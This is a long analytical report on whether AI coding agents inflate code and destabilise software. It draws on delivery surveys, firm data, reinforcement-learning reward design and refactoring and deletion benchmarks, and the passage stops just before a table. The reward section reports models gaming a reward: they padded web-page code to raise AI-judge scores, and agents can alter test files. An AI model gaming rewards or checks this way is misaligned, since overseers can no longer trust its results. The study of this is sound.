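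Even so, the survey compares different people at one moment, so it cannot show whether AI use causes instability. Teams with unstable software may turn to AI because they have so much to fix. The survey also mostly covers older kinds of tools, since 61 percent of respondents had never used AI in agent mode.

RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), an analyst's commentary, notes that in 2024 DORA moved recovery time from its stability metrics to its throughput metrics. A team that breaks its software more often but uses AI to repair it faster can therefore score higher on both throughput and instability. RedMonk, which has Google as a client, also doubts that employees will report honestly on their own effectiveness.

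### How better code can go with more failures

It seems contradictory that teams could have better code and more failed releases, but change fail rate depends on how many changes go into each release as well as on how good each change is. If each change has a probability *p* of being faulty, and a deployment contains *n* independent changes, then:

chance that the deployment fails = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

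Here is an invented team whose code improves slightly with AI while its output grows faster than its number of releases:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 240 |
| Deployments per month | 20 | 24 |
| Changes per deployment | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that a change is faulty | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Chance that a deployment fails | 4.9% | 7.7% |

All three of DORA's results hold for this team. It deploys more often, its code is better, and a larger share of its deployments fail.

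DORA's explanation is that AI helps developers write code, while stability depends on the systems for testing and releasing it. Nearly 40 percent of respondents belonged to groups that did well on both speed and stability, so teams don't have to trade one for the other. But speed doesn't seem to make up for instability. DORA tested whether instability did less harm where AI adoption was high, as it might if teams could repair faults quickly, and found no evidence that it did. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout.

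### DORA's financial model

In spring 2026, DORA published *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools. It reuses the 2025 survey and adds no new measurements of delivery. DORA does not seem to have published a 2026 annual report yet. In late October, GitKraken's announcement for a webinar on delivery metrics, *Your agents write more code. What happened to your DORA metrics?* (2026), still relied on the 2025 findings.

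The guide treats instability as part of a "J-curve", a temporary dip before long-term gains, as developers learn new tools, check more generated code (the "verification tax") and adapt their testing and release systems to more changes. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, similarly told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved before stability did. The dip may be temporary, but instability was higher among heavier AI users in both 2024 and 2025, and neither survey followed the same teams over time to see whether their problems passed.

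InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) summarises the guide's example of a company with 500 engineers. In the first year, AI brings $11.6 million in value for an investment of $8.4 million, a return of 39 percent. The value has three parts:

- Freed developer time is worth $11 million, which implies that AI saves about an eighth of working hours.
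- Extra features bring in almost $1 million of revenue.
- Additional downtime costs $344,000.

The downtime figure comes from assumptions, not data. The company goes from 50 to 56 deployments a year and its change fail rate goes from 5 to 6 percent. Each failure lasts four hours, at $100,000 an hour:

before: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

after: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

Even if the failure rate stayed at 5 percent, the additional deployments would add $120,000, more than a third of the increase.

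None of the model's three parts covers maintenance of the additional code, although DORA warns in the same guide that generating code without proper oversight can lead to long-term technical debt. The model is therefore not evidence that AI pays for itself over the life of a program. DORA also infers from the survey's larger effect on effectiveness that developers gain more time through effectiveness than they lose to instability. This doesn't follow, because the two effects are in standard deviations on different scales and neither can be converted into hours.

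According to InfoQ, the guide cites Stanford University research in which AI raised productivity by 35 to 40 percent on simple tasks in new projects, but often by 10 percent or less on complex legacy code. DORA's 2025 report gives a similar example from a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams with loosely connected software gained 20 to 30 percent, while teams tied closely to the company's central business systems gained little or nothing. If agents do make code more tangled, they could become less useful as a result.

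### More code, but little more finished work

Company work records avoid the problems of self-reported performance. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered code changes, tasks, calendars and the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

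They use difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI with those that adopted it later or not at all. They justify the comparison by arguing that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which plausibly had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

The table gives their estimates from the August 2026 version of the paper. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

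| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | (+12%) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | (+5%) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | (small increase) | (small increase, at most 12%) |

Completed tasks measure output better than lines of code do because a task counts only once the work is in use. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become larger, which would hide a gain in output. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time had not changed.

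They attribute the gap mainly to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The estimated effect on overall employment was close to zero, so the number of people didn't grow to match the added review work. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, describes research with a similar pattern. Developers with AI wrote much more code, but human bottlenecks limited how much new software they released.

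The gap is also consistent with bloat. If lines of code rose by 30 percent and completed tasks by at most 12 percent, code per completed task rose by at least 16 percent (1.30 / 1.12 ≈ 1.16). This rough figure ignores the uncertainty in the 30 percent estimate, and some of the extra lines may be tests, experiments or work that never reached users. Still, it supports the premise that agents lead to more code than a project would otherwise contain, and it comes from companies, which the open-source studies of adoption don't cover.

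The increase in revisions is harder to interpret. It could mean that agents write worse first drafts, but reviewers ask for revisions before merging code, so the merged version may be as good as ever. Jellyfish, which sells tools to companies that are adopting AI, wrote of an earlier version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That is consistent with a rise in revisions if reviewers are catching the extra problems.

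### Whether agents made reviewers less careful

Reviewers who face more code than they can read might start approving changes without much thought. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tested this by following 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The arrival of agents in a project was therefore probably not the cause.

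Without the control group, the study would have seemed to confirm that agents make people complacent. The agent projects differed from the control group mostly in positive ways. Three measures of testing improved slightly, and developers' pull request descriptions became 77 percent longer, though longer descriptions aren't necessarily better, particularly if AI wrote them.

As in the studies of code complexity, developers in the control group may have used other AI tools, including for reviews. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when a project starts using agents than about how AI affects reviewing in general.

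Awan found faster reviews, while Chen and Stratton found slower ones. One likely reason is that companies and open-source projects review code differently. A company may require an approval for every change, so pull requests queue up when there are more of them, while a volunteer can skip or skim a review. The comparisons also differ, since Awan's speed-up is a change over time that both groups shared, whereas Chen and Stratton's slowdown is relative to firms that hadn't adopted agents.

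In companies, some of the checking may also have moved to more senior people. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 percent to 26 percent in a year. Self-reported savings are unreliable, but a fall that large would make sense if people had started counting the time they spend checking.

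### Build results in 2026

More recent data come from CircleCI, whose automated "workflows" build and test a team's software each time a developer submits a change. Workflows run on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, and on the main branch, the shared version that teams normally release from.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an issue of CircleCI's newsletter, describes results from more than 22 million workflows in August 2026. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. CircleCI links the earlier problems to the large, faulty changes that AI was producing at the start of the year. The newsletter doesn't give the success rates, so the size of the recovery is unclear.

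Finished work still lagged behind work in progress. Since the first quarter of 2026, the number of workflows active on a typical day had risen by 40 percent on feature branches but only 17 percent on main branches. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day. The top 5 percent ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier, so teams that were already fast gained disproportionately.

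The newsletter explains the cost of unfinished work with Little's Law, a formula from operations research that holds for any stable queue:

average time per change = average number of changes in progress / changes finished per week

A team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If agents let the team start more work and it has 40 changes in progress, but it still finishes only 10 a week, each change takes an average of four weeks, even if the code is no worse.

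CircleCI sells the service that it presents as part of the solution. It reports figures for its whole customer base over time, without comparing teams that use agents with teams that don't. A failed workflow also differs from a failed deployment, because the tests have caught the fault before users see it. A team could raise its success rate by weakening its tests, but CircleCI reports that teams were running more checks per workflow, which makes this less likely.

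### Whether instability points to complex code

Complex code could cause more releases to fail, since developers and agents are more likely to break something they don't fully understand. But at least three other causes could produce the same rise in DORA's figures:

| Possible cause | What a team would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Larger releases | More failures per release, but not per change | Releasing fewer changes at a time |
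| Weaker tests | No more faults than before, but more of them reaching users | Better tests |
| Overloaded reviewers | Failures concentrated in changes that got little review | Less work in progress, or more reviewers |
| More complex code | More failures in complex files, even for small and well-reviewed changes | Refactoring |

Larger releases are a plausible cause, and DORA recommends small batches partly for this reason. There is little data on how much releases have grown. Chen and Stratton estimate that lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, so the average pull request grew by about 6 percent. But releases could grow a lot without longer pull requests if each release contained more of them.

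Slightly weaker tests can cause a large rise in failures. If developers make ten faults a month and tests catch seven instead of eight, three reach users instead of two, so failures rise by half with no change in the code's quality. However, testing improved slightly in Awan's agent projects, and CircleCI's customers were running more checks, so there is no sign that tests have generally become weaker.

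Overloaded reviewers clearly slow teams down, but it is less clear that they let more faults through. Chen and Stratton found more comments and revisions, and one would expect fewer if reviewers in those firms were approving everything. But Xia and Miller found that developers and agents changed or deleted agents' code sooner, relative to people's code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

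The recovery in CircleCI's data is some evidence that complexity was not the main cause of the failures. Complexity builds up as teams add code, so if it were the main cause, success rates should have kept falling through 2026, but they rose. Better models or more thorough checks may have outweighed a growing complexity problem, but even so, the failure rate fell within months without a large clean-up of old code. The open-source adoption studies also found only modest rises in complexity per function.

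DORA acknowledges that its survey can't explain why instability persisted while throughput recovered. A company could investigate this by tracing each failed deployment in its records to the change that caused it. It could then compare how often changes to complex files and changes to simple files fail, using changes of similar size that had similar tests and review. If changes to complex files failed more often, and agents had made those files complex, the instability would be a sign of maintenance burden.

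## Whether training rewards favour adding code over simplifying it

Some engineers blame the extra code on how AI companies train coding models. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a shorter solution scores no higher than a longer one, and deleting old code risks breaking a test without raising the score. But no published study seems to have measured whether models write longer or more repetitive code after this training than before it, and several other causes could have the same effect.

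### From a task to an updated model

The training method is called reinforcement learning. For coding agents, it typically has four steps:

1. Take a pull request that fixed a problem in a real project. Separate the fix from the tests that came with it, and restore the code to its state before the fix.
2. Describe the problem to the agent and have it make several separate attempts, without showing it those tests.
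3. Apply each attempt's changes to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Compare each reward with the group's average. Adjust the model so that what it did in the better attempts becomes more likely, and what it did in the worse ones less likely.

The first step follows *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes how Alibaba builds rewards for its Qwen models. The scoring follows *Li²SAO* (2026), which also restores protected test files in case the agent changed them. *BugPilot* (2025) used 8 attempts per task, while *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) used 16.

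A common formula for the last step comes from a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It gives each attempt an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

### Why short and long fixes earn the same

Suppose a shop's refund page charges the wrong tax, and an agent makes eight attempts to fix it. One attempt changes 5 lines so that the page calls the tax function the checkout already uses. Another copies that function's logic into the refund page, which takes 80 lines. Both pass the tests, and the other six attempts fail. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are:

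- for each passing attempt, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each failing attempt, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Copying code gets the same advantage as reusing it. If all eight attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero, because there would be no difference in outcome for the formula to compare (*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, 2026). Once a model reliably solves a task, this reward can't teach it to solve the task more simply.

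Equal advantages don't always produce equal updates. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of averaging. One averages over each attempt's tokens before combining the attempts, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a fifth of the penalty it would get in a failed attempt of 2,000. The other averages over all attempts' tokens together, which removes this difference. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites research that found a bias in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. But a response includes all of the agent's reasoning and commands, so an agent that searches for the tax function may produce a longer response and a shorter patch (the set of changes it submits).

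### Why deleting code is a bad bet

Now suppose the agent has a correct fix and notices an old branch of code in the same file, for gift vouchers that the shop no longer sells. If it leaves the branch alone, it earns 1. If it removes the branch, a hidden test breaks with probability *p*:

expected reward for deleting = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

A successful clean-up earns nothing extra, so deleting is never better than keeping the branch and is worse whenever *p* is above zero. For example, suppose all eight attempts fix the tax, four of them also delete the branch, and one of those four breaks a test:

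| What the attempt did | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the branch | 4 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Deleted the branch, and all tests passed | 3 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Deleted the branch, and a test broke | 1 | 0 | −2.65 |

The attempts that deleted the branch have an average advantage of −0.38, compared with +0.38 for those that kept it. Training therefore makes deletion less likely, even though deletion worked three times out of four.

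Tests can fail a reasonable deletion. In an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. For instance, a hidden test might call a voucher function that the original developer happened to leave in place, and so fail a solution that removed it.

Harmful deletions can also pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for this kind of training, in which at least one wrong solution passed on 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that two training sets, SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE, count only the tests on two fixed lists, so breaking any other test does not lower the agent's reward. The value of *p* therefore depends on what the tests cover as well as whether the code was safe to remove.

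The same risk applies to any edit of working code, including a needless rewrite, so the reward also discourages some kinds of bloat. But the safest change is usually to leave existing code alone and add new code beside it, as the 80-line fix does, so a pass-or-fail reward leans towards addition.

Training can only penalise deletions that the model attempts, so how much this changes a model depends on how often it tries to delete code. The effect may not show up in patch size, because a model that leaves dead code in place doesn't write more code than before.

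### Which rewards developers use

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. For bug repair and resolving issues in whole projects, the main reward was whether the code ran and passed its tests. The survey excluded papers that used a generic success signal without analysing it, so plain pass-or-fail rewards are probably more common than in its sample.

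Some systems use other signals. SWE-RL scores a patch by its similarity to a reference, so if the original developer fixed the refund page in 5 lines, an 80-line copy would score worse. Posterior-GRPO adds a score for the quality of the model's reasoning, but only when the code passes its tests. Masud and colleagues list readability among the goals that are hard to combine with correctness in a single number.

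Qwen Team describes four sources of reward: tests for changes to existing projects, AI judges for web pages, feedback from users, and an AI agent that inspects large projects built from scratch. The team acknowledges that pass-or-fail rewards can't distinguish a fix for a bug's root cause from a workaround that hides the symptoms, and lists better rewards for this as future work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also criticises rewards based only on running the code, because they can't favour a better-designed patch.

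User feedback could penalise bloat, but only if users complain about it. Qwen Team analysed 535,737 rounds of conversation between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. About 20 percent of the engineers' replies were negative, and 78 percent of the complaints concerned faulty execution or misunderstood requests. The other 22 percent covered everything else, including any complaints about unnecessary code. Engineers may also not notice bloat until long after the conversation ends.

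The companies behind the most widely used agents publish few details of their rewards, which may already include some penalty for bloat.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

Tests miss much of what maintainers care about. METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 agent-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks on which agents produced a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points lower than the share on which they passed the tests.

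Maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the problem, breaking other code, or being of poor quality, though all of these patches would have earned full marks from the benchmark's tests. But METR groups verbose code with unusual style and ignored project conventions under poor quality, so the study doesn't show how many patches were rejected for bloat. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after feedback.

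If training on tests steadily made code worse, the gap between test results and maintainers' acceptance rates should be wider for newer models, but the evidence for this is weak. In METR's study, acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Better test results therefore didn't have to come at the expense of quality, whatever rewards these companies used. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

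### Whether training makes code longer

There is direct evidence that a reward can cause bloat, but it comes from web pages scored by AI judges, not from code scored by tests. Qwen Team trained models to build the pages. When the judges saw only source code and screenshots, the models learned to write increasingly verbose CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a page's appearance and behaviour, because this raised their scores. When the judge instead scored recordings of a program clicking buttons and filling in forms on the page, the length of the code stayed stable and the pages scored better in testing. Tests don't reward extra code in the same way, because it doesn't help to pass them.

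For pass-or-fail rewards, published comparisons of early and late training have measured how agents work rather than how much code they leave behind. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that its agent took more turns per task as training went on. *CodeMidas* (2026) found that agents searched and read more of the codebase before their first edit and ran more checks after their last one.

The closest thing to a test of the claim is a small experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to repair short functions. They measured over-editing as the share of a function that the model changed beyond the smallest possible fix. The model over-edited more when it was rewarded for correctness alone (0.189) than when the reward also penalised large edits (0.050).

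That result doesn't show that the training increased over-editing, because the untrained model's score, 0.089, comes from a separate test with only one bug per function. Two of the trained models scored about twice as high on the main test as on that one. If the same held for the untrained model, it would have scored about 0.17 on the main test, so training on correctness would have made little difference. This estimate is crude, since a third model's scores on the two tests differed by a factor of seven.

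Kadam similarly concluded that biases towards long responses plausibly contribute to verbose code, but that the research on these biases did not examine code quality. Kadam knew of no study that directly measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

To test whether training favours adding code over simplifying it, anyone who trains these models could give the same tasks to versions saved before, during and after training, then compare patch length, duplicated logic and the amount of old code removed. The comparison should cover only tasks that every version solves, because a stronger model also solves harder tasks, which may need longer patches.

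### Other reasons models might add code

The choice of training tasks could matter as much as the reward. Qwen Team accepts a task only if its tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code. This rule would exclude pure refactoring, which leaves behaviour unchanged, so ordinary tests give the same result before and after. A model trained only on tasks selected this way gets plenty of practice at fixing bugs and adding features, but none of its tasks have simplification as the goal. Changing the reward without changing the tasks would only partly fix this.

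Models may also pick up the habit of adding code earlier, when they learn to predict existing code. Source files contain the code people kept, while the code they deleted appears only in the project's history. *CROCODIL* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can have the habit before a particular round of reinforcement learning. On tasks that only the trained model solved, the original model tended to add helper functions and other code that nobody had requested. Training with a reward for similarity kept the model's edits within the requested scope, although the trained model sometimes skipped small edits that the task required. The original model may already have had other reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of learning from existing code. Kadam also cites a study in which language models wrote shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions,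 so the way models learn doesn't always lead to long code.

An agent can't reuse a function it hasn't found. If the 80-line fix comes from an agent that never opened the checkout code, better search would help more than a different reward. CodeMidas's finding that agents search more after training suggests that pass-or-fail rewards could even reduce this kind of duplication. But seeing more code may also lead agents to write larger patches. *Refine After Generation* (2026), which examines why automated repair systems write large patches, found that limiting how much code the system sees and how many times it revises its patch made patches smaller, according to a summary by Vaughan (2026).

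Prompts are another possible cause. People mostly ask for a feature or a fix, and models may interpret "fix my function" as a request to improve it too. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, over-editing fell in all 50 model configurations they tested. But according to Vaughan's summary, instructions to make minimal changes did not reduce patch size in repair systems. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues used short, self-contained functions, while the repair systems worked on whole projects.

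Finally, people may prefer answers that look thorough. Many models are trained partly with rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Kadam cites research that attributed most of the improvement in this reward to longer answers. If raters also mistake longer code for more careful code, this training would encourage bloat even if no tests were involved.

These causes can all operate together. Most likely, models start reinforcement learning with a tendency to add code, and pass-or-fail rewards do little to correct it.

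### Pressures towards less code

Some training penalises length, but often not the length of the patch. Ruan and colleagues penalise an agent for writing more than 2,048 tokens in a single turn. An 80-line patch takes roughly 1,000 tokens, so it would not trigger the penalty, and an agent can avoid the penalty on a larger patch by spreading it over several turns.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) includes a bonus that depends on the length of the code itself:

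bonus = max(0, 0.25 − 0.002 × lines of code)

The brevity bonus is 0.24 for a 5-line answer and 0.09 for an 80-line answer. If the model had to output a whole program of up to 125 lines, removing a 20-line branch would raise the bonus by 0.04. If passing the tests is worth 1, even this bonus favours the deletion only when the chance of breaking a test is below 4 percent.

Limits on the length of an attempt can also influence whether a model adds code or reuses it. BugPilot, for example, capped its model's context at 64,000 tokens. Writing 80 lines uses more tokens than writing 5, but finding and reading the function to reuse may use even more, so a tight limit could encourage the model to duplicate code instead.

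Long tasks, in which an agent has to build on its own earlier work, are the most promising source of pressure to simplify. Suppose that removing the voucher branch would raise the chance of getting the next change right from 60 to 70 percent, that *p* is 10 percent, and that the agent earns a reward only if everything passes at the end. Deleting the branch then succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for keeping it, so the reward would favour deletion. The assumed benefit may be too large. Trivedi and Schmitt found that tidier code made an agent slightly cheaper to run but no more successful, and in Pan and colleagues' three-change sequences, agents had no clear disadvantage on their own code when it passed its tests. Training tasks may need many more than three changes before untidy code substantially reduces an agent's reward.

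## How to measure good deletion and refactoring

Rewarding agents for simplifying code, or finding out which agents do it well, requires a way to score the result. Researchers published several benchmarks for this in 2026. Agents do much better on them when the instructions spell out what to change than when they have to work it out themselves. An agent can raise nearly any of these scores without making the code easier to maintain.

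### Why fewer lines is a poor measure

A good deletion removes everything obsolete and nothing that the software still needs. A good refactoring keeps the behaviour the same and makes the next change easier. Neither definition mentions length. Here is a function from a shop's website, followed by two shorter versions:

```
# Original
def refund(order):
    if order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("Already refunded")
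    if order.shipped:
        return order.total - order.delivery_fee
    return order.total

# Shorter, but without the safety check
def refund(order):
    if order.shipped:
        return order.total - order.delivery_fee
    return order.total

# Shorter, but harder to read and change
def refund(order):
    if order.refunded: raise ValueError("Already refunded")
    return order.total - order.shipped * order.delivery_fee
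```

Without the check, a customer can claim the same refund twice. The last, compressed version behaves like the original, but to see why, a reader has to know that Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 in arithmetic. It also makes a likely next change harder. If a developer later stores the shipping date in `order.shipped`, the original still works, but the compressed version crashes because Python can't multiply a date by a fee.

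An agent could also save lines by deleting the test that tries to refund an order twice. The software would behave as before, but no test would fail if someone later removed the check against double refunds by mistake.

Good refactoring may barely shorten a codebase, or even lengthen it. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) contains 100 large human refactorings, which removed an average of 1,415 lines and added 1,190. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu et al., 2026) includes a refactoring of NASA's F Prime flight software that changed 244 files and left the code 77 lines longer.

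### How agents refactor in practice

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to Java projects, 89 percent of them by OpenAI's Codex. A program that recognises 103 kinds of refactoring found at least one in 39 percent of the commits. In 26 percent, the commit message also contained a keyword that suggested an intention to refactor. That figure probably overstates deliberate refactoring, because the keywords include words as general as "add" and "fix". The commits also don't show whether a developer had asked for the refactoring.

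The table compares agents' refactorings with human ones from earlier research. A signature is the part of a function or class that other code uses, such as its name and inputs.

| What the refactoring changes | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures only ("high-level") | Renaming a method | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Signatures and the code inside ("medium-level") | Moving part of a long method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
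| Only the code inside ("low-level") | Renaming a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The two profiles are very similar. The "high-level" label is misleading because this group includes simple renames, so the table doesn't show that half of the refactorings were design changes. The most common operation for agents was renaming a variable, which made up 7.6 percent of their refactorings, compared with 3.3 percent for people.

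Agents and people seem to refactor for different reasons. A language model labelled the purpose of each agent commit, and only 1.1 percent were mainly meant to remove duplication, compared with 13.7 percent for people. The true gap may be smaller, because the human figure comes from a Microsoft survey of developers, and because the model tended to use "maintainability" as a catch-all label, which could hide some removal of duplicates.

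The typical agent commit left the number of code smells unchanged. Medium-level refactorings did more, shortening the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines. Human refactoring isn't reliably effective either. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 10 percent of refactorings removed code smells and more than 30 percent introduced new ones.

### Benchmarks for refactoring

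Commit histories show what agents changed, but not whether they could have done better. Benchmarks can test this by giving every agent the same task. CodeTaste and SWE-Bench ProMax take their tasks from refactorings that developers made in open-source projects. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with clean code and has an agent add known flaws, so the original code serves as a model answer.

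| Benchmark | Tasks | Average size | Main score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTaste | 100, in 6 languages | 92 files | Share of structural rules satisfied, or zero if tests get worse | 69.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170, in 7 languages | 11.5 files, not counting tests | Share of tasks on which all tests pass | 41.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| SmellBench | 294, in Python | 3.8 files | An AI judge's rating of how fully the flaw is gone | 50.34 out of 100 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

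The models in the table are about a year older than those in use in December 2026.

CodeTaste's score combines behaviour and structure:

score = (1 if the tests show no new failures, otherwise 0) × share of rules satisfied

Each task has about 80 rules, which an AI agent wrote and a program checks. Most require a pattern to be removed from the code, such as calls to an outdated function. The others require a pattern to appear at least once. If the agent being tested satisfies 60 of 80 rules, it scores 0.75, or zero if it has broken a test.

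The 69.6 percent in the table is for detailed instructions, which average 1,921 characters. When Thillen and colleagues gave agents instructions of about 38 characters that named only a general area to improve, GPT-5.2's score fell to 7.9 percent. It rose to 15.1 percent when the agent wrote a plan first, and to 20.6 percent when the agent wrote several plans and a model that knew the human solution picked the plan closest to it.

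An agent given vague instructions may score low even when its refactoring is good, because the rules give credit only for the particular change the developers chose. But some of the failures were real. In one, an agent added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of lines that referred to the old structure. In another, it fixated on a typo in a class name and ignored the wider problem.

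For SWE-Bench ProMax, experts rewrote every task description and removed tests that rejected valid solutions or checked things the description didn't mention. The agents' most common failure was stopping too early. They often edited the central files correctly but missed other code that depended on them. About 90 percent of the human refactorings changed 20 files or fewer, while about 90 percent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed no more than about 10. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.2 scored 41.2 percent with the OpenHands agent and 21.8 percent with a simpler one.

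SmellBench shows that passing tests can be a poor measure of structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the Qwen Code agent, passed the tests in 93.9 percent of cases but scored only 50.34 for removing structural flaws. The judge gave the original clean code 96.6, so the low score isn't just due to harsh judging. All the models did poorly on "shotgun surgery", a flaw in which one logical change requires edits in many places. These cases involved an average of 5.7 files, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited only 2.7. Agents had just 20 minutes per task, and many ran out of time.

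### Scoring a deletion

A deletion can go wrong by removing too much or too little. Two standard measures, precision and recall, capture these errors separately:

precision = lines correctly deleted / all lines the agent deleted

recall = lines correctly deleted / all lines it should have deleted

Suppose a shop stops selling gift vouchers, which makes ten lines of voucher code obsolete. An agent deletes eight of those lines, along with four lines of refund code that the shop still needs.

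- Precision is 8/12 = 0.67, because four of the twelve deletions were wrong (over-removal).
- Recall is 8/10 = 0.80, because two obsolete lines remain (under-removal).

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / 1.47 = 0.73

An agent can score perfectly on either precision or recall and still do the job badly. Deleting the entire 200-line file gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 10/200 = 0.05, while deleting a single voucher line gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1. F1 is low in both cases, but it doesn't measure how much each error matters. The two leftover voucher lines are a nuisance, whereas the four missing refund lines could stop customers getting their money back.

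*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 387 cases in which developers had removed logging code, which records what a program does as it runs. The agents received the source file and a description of the goal, but had to decide which logging code to remove. The table gives results, as percentages, for four of the eight combinations of agent and model. A full match means that the agent removed the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone.

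| Agent and model | Precision | Recall | Tasks with over-removal | Tasks with under-removal | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.9 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 54.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 49.2 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 41.1 | 11.1 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.2 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 39.3 | 13.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 40.1 | 19.6 |

Codex was relatively cautious, so it left more logging code behind, while Claude Code removed too much in almost two-thirds of the tasks. For every combination, at least 95.6 percent of outputs were valid code, so a basic validity check would have missed nearly all of these differences.

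The full-match rates make the agents look worse than they were, because reasonable developers can disagree about which log messages to keep. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues treat the human change as a reference, not the only right answer. Agents matched it more often when they could also read the commit message and the developers' discussion, so some of the mismatches were due to missing information.

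### Finding obsolete code across a project

The logging tasks each concern one file. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, a separate team, test whether agents can find obsolete code anywhere in a project. They built 200 tasks from 34 popular Python projects:

1. Find code that developers deleted at some point in the project's history.
2. Put it back into a newer version without changing the current code.
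3. Keep the task only if the old code makes at least one group of tests fail.
4. Ask an agent to clean up the project, without letting it see those tests.

The average task has 257 obsolete lines spread over about 16 files. The benchmark's deletion coverage metric is recall, so an agent that deleted everything would get a perfect score on it. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues therefore also run the tests and count a task as resolved only if all tests pass.

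GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven models, deleted an average of 76.2 percent of the obsolete lines per task but resolved only 23 percent of the tasks. Thorough deletion was not enough to resolve a task, since 12.4 percent of the unresolved attempts across all models had removed at least 90 percent of the obsolete code.

Another experiment, on 40 of the tasks, replaced the request for clean-up with a general request to repair the software. The recovery score below is the share of failing test files that the agent repaired, or zero if it broke any test file that had passed before. All figures are percentages.

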